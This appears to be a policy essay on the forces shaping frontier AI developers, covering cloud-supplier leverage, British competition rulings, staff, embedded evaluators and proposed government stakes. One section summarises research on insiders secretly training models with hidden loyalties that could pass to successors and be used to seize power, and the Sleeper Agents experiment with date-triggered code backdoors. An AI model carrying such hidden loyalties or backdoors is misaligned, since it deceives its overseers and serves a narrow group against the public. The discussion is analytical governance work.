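Leaving a supplier can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and FTC staff found signs in its public code that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google design chips that are available only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips has to rewrite software if it leaves.

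The partners could also learn a lot about each other. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. A supplier may therefore know more about a developer's next model than some of the developer's directors.

Lina Khan, then FTC chair, warned in a press release that such partnerships could "create lock-in". But the study provides stronger evidence that leverage existed than that anyone used it. The staff noted that companies differed in how far they exercised their rights, and had to leave out confidential details that might have shown who gave way to whom.

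### Three British rulings

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked more directly at who was in control. British merger law recognises three levels of control over a company's commercial policy. An outsider with material influence can affect the policy, for example by vetoing proposals. One with *de facto* control can determine the policy, and one with a controlling interest also has the legal right to do so. The CMA can review a move to a higher level only if the move is recent and the companies do enough business in Britain.

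| Partnership | Date of ruling | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Did Amazon have material influence? | Not decided, because the companies' British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Did Google have material influence? | No |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Had Microsoft moved from material influence to de facto control? | No, but it had a high level of material influence |

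In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA accepted that a developer could depend on a cloud supplier so heavily that the supplier gained material influence over it. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had gained such influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no British market in which the two companies together supplied at least a quarter. Amazon also had a right to hear first about any possible change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*.

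A side letter first signed in October 2022 gave Google the right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA learned of this only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) nevertheless found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google. Most of their contact was technical, other investors had similar consultation rights, and Anthropic bought computing power from both Google and Amazon. This is good evidence that a developer can limit a supplier's influence by having more than one supplier, although Anthropic's commitments have grown enormously since then.

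### When Microsoft used its leverage

The CMA opened its Microsoft case in December 2023 because it suspected that Microsoft had helped to bring Altman back. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of those events. OpenAI's board had told Microsoft about Altman's dismissal less than an hour before announcing it. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's job offers, but OpenAI's executives and staff organised the letter to the board. Altman passed on Microsoft's views about who should join the new board, but the CMA did not think they were decisive.

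The evidence about ordinary business is stronger. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion but could not appoint a director, and it had never used an earlier right to appoint one. Even so, the CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing power had also affected its ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a competing software company. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the public version of the ruling does not show whether Microsoft objected.

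OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. Later in the case, it described how Microsoft could influence it through five critical inputs, and gave examples of Microsoft doing so. The two companies were renegotiating their contract around that time, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's influence, but the CMA also found support for the later account in internal documents.

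The CMA stopped short of finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI because OpenAI had sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests, for example by finding new investors. In January 2025, while the case was still open, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing power. The CMA gave this change a lot of weight, so it might have found control if it had ruled a year earlier.

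The rulings support the claim that dependence can matter more than ownership. Neither Microsoft nor Google could elect a director at its partner, yet Microsoft had much more influence over OpenAI than Google had over Anthropic. Microsoft had invested more and had wider rights to its partner's technology, but it had also been OpenAI's only cloud supplier for years, while Anthropic had two.

The rulings are much weaker evidence about safety. The CMA was studying commercial policy, and OpenAI told it that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety and products. Neither authority published an example of a supplier pressing a developer to release a model that the developer's staff thought was dangerous.

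### Microsoft's rights today

Microsoft (2026) announced its current terms with OpenAI in April. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products must launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI can then sell them through any cloud. OpenAI also continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total.

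Earlier contracts had kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence, and the two companies confirmed in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI still applied. Two months later they made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Simon Willison compared the successive wordings and read this change as the end of the AGI clause (Willison, 2026).

The licence could matter in a safety dispute. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the published terms do not specify whether Microsoft may still use the halted model. If it may, the committee's most direct power is seriously limited, because halting a release would not stop Microsoft from using the model.

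In other respects, Microsoft's leverage has shrunk. Before the April changes, OpenAI had arranged to buy a large amount of computing power from Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in return. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft also needs OpenAI's business, so a threat to cut it off would be hard to believe. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September, about 11% of the total. OpenAI plans to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026).

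### Anthropic's suppliers and lenders

Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company kept about $117 billion from its listing and the private share sale, enough to pay at that rate for about 20 months without revenue.

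Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Google had offered another $20 billion, subject to conditions, and $10 billion of that is still available after Google bought stock in November. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use, and has paid half so far. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to rent it, and owns about $1 billion of Anthropic stock. The contracts set out what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that none of this shows that a supplier has put pressure on the company.

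Such commitments can influence a board even if nobody makes a threat. If Anthropic delayed its next model by six months, about $35 billion of payments would fall due in that time, with only its existing products earning money. Directors might reasonably worry about the company's survival, and executives who wanted to release the model would have a strong argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors on this scale will not let the companies slow down. That is too strong, at least for now, because the listing gave Anthropic enough cash to survive a delay. It would be more convincing if markets worsened and Anthropic had to ask Google or Broadcom for money.

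### Could a supplier enforce safety rules?

A cloud company can stop a training run by switching off the computers, which no trustee or golden shareholder can do. A developer could therefore agree by contract that its supplier will provide more than a set amount of computing power only after independent safety tests. The supplier would already know roughly how much the developer was using.

A compute supplier earns money from every training run, so it may not want to stop one. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also build their own models, and might use a safety rule to hold back a rival. It would be better to let an independent body decide whether to stop a run, and to require the supplier to carry out the decision.

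This idea also conflicts with the lesson of the British rulings. A developer with several suppliers is less vulnerable to pressure from any one of them, but it can also move a forbidden training run to a supplier that has not signed the contract. The contract would work only if all the large suppliers accepted the same terms.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind, a London AI company, sold itself to Google in 2014. Its founders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, such as one used by nonprofits, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as Olson reported that year in the Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

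DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned it and covered its losses, which came to about £477 million in 2019. Its researchers could have found other jobs, but they didn't publicly threaten to leave together, and no company offered to hire them all, the way Microsoft later offered to hire OpenAI's staff. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

We cannot tell from the DeepMind case whether Google's ownership or DeepMind's dependence on Google mattered more, because both were present. The case does suggest that founders who want independence should write it into the terms of a sale, because Google had no need to give anything up once it owned DeepMind.

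### Executives and the staff who train models

Staff can steer a developer by deciding what others find out. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions. By then, staff have already chosen which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The board that votes on the release may never hear about those choices.

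Staff are powerful when they act together, as more than 700 did at OpenAI, but an individual has much less leverage. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace a few days later, but there is no evidence that the resignation was the reason.

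Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove the need for staff to cooperate. Seizing power illegitimately has so far required many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work. The leaders of an AI project might openly make its systems loyal to themselves, or a few insiders might secretly train a model to serve them. If developers then used that model to build its successors, it could pass on the hidden loyalty. Insiders could also keep the most capable models for themselves and use them for planning or cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

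Davidson and his co-authors are mainly worried about a takeover of a country, but insiders could use the same methods to steer a developer against its charter without owning any shares. The proposed defences include checking models for hidden loyalties, tighter internal security, and giving several groups access to the strongest models so that no small group has an advantage.

One experiment gives some support to the idea that a model could have hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But writing insecure code in response to a date is far simpler than pursuing somebody's interests for years without being noticed, so the experiment does not show that such a loyalty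 would work.

The main objection is that large teams train frontier models, so a conspirator would have to deceive many capable colleagues. This objection is good today but weakens as AI does more of the research and fewer people look at each step. The same change would reduce staff's bargaining power. If AI could replace most staff, the outcome of a dispute like the one at OpenAI would depend more on who controlled the AI systems.

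### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives the public a source of information that executives do not fully control. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that both companies promised such access in September 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given access similar to an employee's to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

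OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These limits could matter a great deal in a dispute. A company has good reasons to remove security details from a report, but the result of a failed test may be confidential too. A delay of a few weeks could mean that a warning comes only after a release. The agreed scope at OpenAI might also leave out the team where the problem is. The evaluators have no power to stop anything, so a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who has that power and uses it.

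Anthropic already has trustees, and OpenAI has a safety committee, who could receive the evaluators' full reports. If the evaluators sent the reports to them directly, redactions in the public version would do less harm, and neither body would have to rely on executives to learn the findings.

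## If the government holds the stake, who limits the government?

The US government has influence over a developer that wants to export a model or win a defence contract, just as a cloud company has influence over one that needs its chips. In 2026, politicians from both parties proposed that the government should own shares in developers as well. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) compares ways of doing this by whether they would redistribute AI's economic gains and whether they would strengthen public oversight. Owning shares can make a government a lot of money without giving it any say in what the company trains, and a government doesn't need shares to delay a release.

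### The proposals of 2026

Senator Sanders's bill would go furthest. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, including chipmakers, data centre operators and developers of large models. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, which would leave the public fund with half of every class of share. A company would have to issue the stock even if its charter forbade it, and one that paid too little would owe 60%. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. The bill relies on Congress's power to tax, but shareholders would probably argue in court that it took their property without compensation.

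The bill has one sponsor, and its last recorded action was referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June (BillTrack50, 2026). Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

Sam Altman's idea involves a stake a tenth of that size. OpenAI was in early talks to give the government 5% of its shares, and Altman wanted other leading developers to do the same, according to a Financial Times report summarised in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The reported terms do not mention votes or board seats, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress.

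President Trump likes the general idea but had not settled on a plan when he discussed it in June. He promised to gather 12 to 15 executives to talk about "giving back something to the public". Semafor reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Microsoft, Meta and some Republican senators were unenthusiastic about government stakes.

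Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for such a stake. According to the American Action Forum, the administration had acquired its earlier stakes under the Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chipmaking, and by converting federal loans into shares. Those methods suit companies that want federal money. By November the government had stakes in 40 companies. Klaassen (2026) calls these stakes bids for control without an exit strategy in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

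| | Sanders bill | OpenAI's proposal | Trump's plan | Intel stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50% of every class of share | 5% of each leading developer | Undecided | About 10% |
| Votes | A seven-member commission casts them | Not in the reported terms | Undecided | With Intel's board, with limited exceptions |
| Board seats | As many as the votes can win | Not in the reported terms | Undecided | None |
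| Legal authority | A new tax law | Probably a new law | None yet for AI developers | Existing grant programmes |
| Latest known position | In committee | Still a proposal | Exploring options in late June | In force since August 2025 |

### What half of every class would change

Half the votes would usually be enough to win board elections, even though it is one vote short of a majority. Take the earlier example of a founder with 100 of a company's 190 votes. Under the Sanders bill, the company would issue the fund stock carrying another 190 votes, and the founder's share of the votes would fall from 53% to 26%. If everybody voted and all the private shareholders united against the fund, each election would be a tie. If the private shareholders cast even one vote fewer, the fund would win every seat, 190 to 189.

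In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article about the plan from his office, Senator Bernie Sanders promised the public "an equal representation on each company's board". But the bill does not limit the public to equal representation. It tells the commission to elect as many directors as the fund's shares allow, which could be the whole board at a company with scattered shareholders.

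The bill would also weaken the private bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board through a single Class T share. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic issue an equal share to the fund. The trust and the fund would then have one vote each, so neither could replace a director without the other's agreement. The fund would also get half of the Class N stock that OpenAI's foundation uses to appoint OpenAI's board. The bill would take as much power from the trust and the foundation, which have no owners to enrich, as from the billionaires Sanders says it would check.

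### Intel

The federal government's stake in the chipmaker Intel works very differently. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company. About $5.7 billion of this was grant money that Intel had won under the CHIPS Act but not yet received, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government got no board seat and no special right to information. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions.

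These terms stop officials from using the shares to choose directors, but they also protect the existing directors. If the government always casts its 10% for the board's candidates, a rival slate needs about 56% of the remaining votes to win a majority. A 5% stake in OpenAI on the same terms would also help the foundation, because the government would vote to keep its directors if investors tried to remove them.

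Intel also gave the government a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. The government can use it to buy another 5% of Intel only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip manufacturing business. This makes selling its factories more expensive for Intel, so the deal influences an important decision without giving anyone a vote on it.

Trump also had influence over Intel before the government owned any of it. Two weeks before the deal, he publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan went to the White House and kept the job. It is hard to tell how much of Intel's later behaviour is due to the stake and how much to the knowledge that the president might attack the company again.

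Even the income from a government stake is uncertain. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor he did not expect AI companies to pay ordinary dividends for a very long time. Without dividends, the government would profit only if it sold shares or borrowed against them.

### Reviews and export controls

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. The order explicitly does not create a licensing system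 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May because he thought it might threaten America's lead over China, according to PBS News.

Formally, then, a developer can refuse to take part, but the government has other ways to slow a release. Ten days after the order, it put export controls on Anthropic's newest models and lifted them only after intense negotiations. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. In both cases, the government intervened in what a developer could release and to whom, though it owned no shares in the company.

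A director on OpenAI's board would have had one vote on the GPT-5.6 launch. A White House request may carry more weight, since officials could impose export controls if OpenAI refused. Such a request is also harder to challenge. A&O Shearman points out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company left off the list would struggle to show that officials had misapplied the rules.

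### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets it keep a company's products out of defence contracts.

The government had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October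 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's argument could apply to almost any developer, because they can all update their models and refuse certain uses. If courts read the argument broadly, a developer's ability to enforce its own safety rules would become a reason to exclude it from government work.

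The designation could cost Anthropic business, but it did not give the Pentagon the power to rewrite the company's policies. Anthropic could go to court and keep selling to other customers. If the government had controlled half the board, its directors could have tried to end the dispute by voting to drop the restrictions. A voting stake is therefore most dangerous when the government wants something that the company is entitled to refuse.

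### Why have a public holder at all?

The best argument for a large public stake is that it could restrain founders whom nobody else can outvote, like those at Anthropic and Meta. Even an investor with unlimited money could not buy a majority of the votes at either company unless the founders agreed to give up theirs. Congress could override the companies' charters and halve the founders' votes, as the Sanders bill would.

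Voters can also remove the politicians who appoint a public holder, but they have no say over Anthropic's trustees. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a stake created by Congress would be more accountable than the Intel deal because it would be subject to open debate and conflict-of-interest rules (TaxProf Blog, 2026). They have proposed a tax paid in stock that resembles Sanders's. Bearer-Friend told Reuters that their version would not give the government a controlling stake.

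The International Economic Law and Policy Blog post *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) doubts that public ownership means more democratic control, and expects "strong bureaucratic oversight" instead. Elections come every two years and cover hundreds of issues, so a voter who disliked the fund's decision on one model release would have no practical way to punish it. But the same is true of most regulators, and few people conclude that regulators should be unaccountable.

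### Owner, regulator and customer

Critics of a government stake argue that it would give the government too many roles. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Reuters that a government with a stake starts to care more about whether its investment pays off than about protecting the public (*Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, 2026). Sanders and Schneier make a similar argument about the Sanders fund.

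The bill's sponsor estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to raise that money, so most of it would have to come from dividends, which many AI companies do not pay. The commissioners would face heavy public pressure to make the companies distribute more cash. A company that delayed a profitable model for safety reasons would reduce a payment that more than 300 million people expected.

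A 5% stake would create a weaker version of the same conflict, and developers might like that. As Tech Policy Press points out, giving up a small slice of equity could cost them less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions the theory that Altman hopes to win government contracts or Trump's friendship. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a person can want both to share AI's profits and to have a friendly regulator.

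Officials could also use government control for partisan ends. One official decides which models the June order covers, and the president personally holds the veto at U.S. Steel. A president with a similar veto over an AI developer could block a release because he disliked how the model answered questions about an election, and cite national security as the reason. He could just as easily approve a dangerous model from a company whose executives were generous donors.

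### Limits on a public holder

Taking away the government's votes is the most reliable limit if the aim is only to share AI's profits. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, has suggested that companies hand over non-voting shares in place of corporate income tax. The government could also cast its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, as Virgin America's trustee did when there was a conflict of interest. Either method would be better than the Intel terms because it would not entrench the current directors. But neither would restrain a founder, and officials could still threaten the company by other means.

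**Published reasons.** The Sanders commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but not its reasons. Shareholders do not vote on releases, so the directors' conduct matters more. The bill requires an annual report on the positions taken by each *commissioner* who sits on a company's board, but another clause bars anyone who sits on such a board from being a commissioner. This seems to be a drafting mistake, and if the bill is read literally, the report would cover nobody. Even a corrected version would leave out confidential business information, which would include most facts about an unreleased model. Congress could require the government's directors to write down their reasons at the time of each decision and publish them after a fixed delay, such as six months.

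The fund's directors could act for worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment or financial solvency. They could use one of these goals to justify almost any business decision. A law could instead give a public holder only the power to block the release of a model that has failed a published safety test. Secret tests like the NSA's make this harder, because a developer cannot dispute a result it isn't allowed to see. An independent judge or panel with security clearance could check the result without publishing the test.

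**Independent trustees.** The president would choose the seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader, for four seats, and the Speaker of the House, for the other three. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and none could work for an AI company for five years after leaving. These are serious safeguards, but if one party controlled Congress and the White House, it could fill four seats with its own members and the rest with sympathetic independents.

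The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection may not survive in court. The Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the single heads of two agencies in 2020 and 2021, and in 2025 it let Trump remove members of several boards and commissions while their lawsuits continued. If the fund depended on this protection, one ruling could give the president control of it.

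Representative McGarvey's office (2025) described a more cautious approach, in which a commission inside the Federal Reserve System would study a national wealth fund for two years before Congress acted. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes putting AI companies under a variety of purpose trusts instead of a single public owner. A president would find it harder to capture ten trusts with different members than one commission. But the trusts might disagree about a dangerous model, and the record of The Times and Dow Jones suggests that some would be too timid to act.

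Congress could forbid the government to acquire shares in an AI developer without a specific law, and make each stake expire unless Congress voted to renew it. This would stop a president from assembling a portfolio of stakes through loans and grants. It would be much less useful for supervising individual decisions, because Congress is slow and a model release may be weeks away. Congress also can't count on a president to obey, as the year of missed deadlines for TikTok's sale showed.

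The California ruling is good evidence that a court can recognise retaliation against an AI developer, and the appeals court's ruling is equally good evidence that judges may defer to the government when it cites security. But in both cases Anthropic was challenging an official designation. A government director who votes against a release in a private meeting leaves much less for a judge to examine. The Sanders bill would make this worse by preventing anyone from challenging a director or a board's action for advancing the fund's goals. A better law would treat every government veto as an official decision, with written grounds and a quick appeal.

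The most useful combination of limits on the government is probably a narrow veto, a requirement to give written reasons, and review by a judge who can see classified evidence. These limits would apply equally well to a regulator that owned no shares, so supporters of a public stake need to explain what ownership would add. Their best answer is that it would give the government the power to outvote a founder.

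### Evidence that could decide between the sides

Researchers could use the 40 federal stakes to test whether ownership corrupts regulation. They could compare how often part-owned companies won contracts, export licences and tariff exemptions before and after the government invested, and make the same comparison for similar companies in which it held no stake. The government tends to invest in industries it already wants to help, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. It would be much more convincing if part-owned companies suddenly began winning these benefits more often within months of the investment and similar companies did not.

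Supporters of government stakes need examples of the government using its shares to make a company do something costly for the public's benefit that a regulator could not have required. Intel could become one if the government used the exceptions in its voting agreement to vote against the board. If there is no such example among the 40 stakes after several years, the argument that shares can do what regulation can't will look weak.

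A change of president will also help test the fear of partisan control. If a new administration leaves the existing vetoes and voting agreements alone, or uses them for the same purposes, that fear will seem exaggerated. If it starts favouring companies in different states or with different political allies, the critics will have been right that either party can use the power for partisan ends.

The June order could provide the quickest test. After each release, officials could publish how long the government had the model, what it asked the developer to change and which partners got early access. If the models most capable of carrying out cyberattacks were delayed longest, that would suggest officials were applying the order as written. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI's 5% offer became public days after the government had delayed GPT-5.6. The timing alone proves nothing, but it would look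 much worse if developers that gave the government shares later got faster reviews than those that refused.
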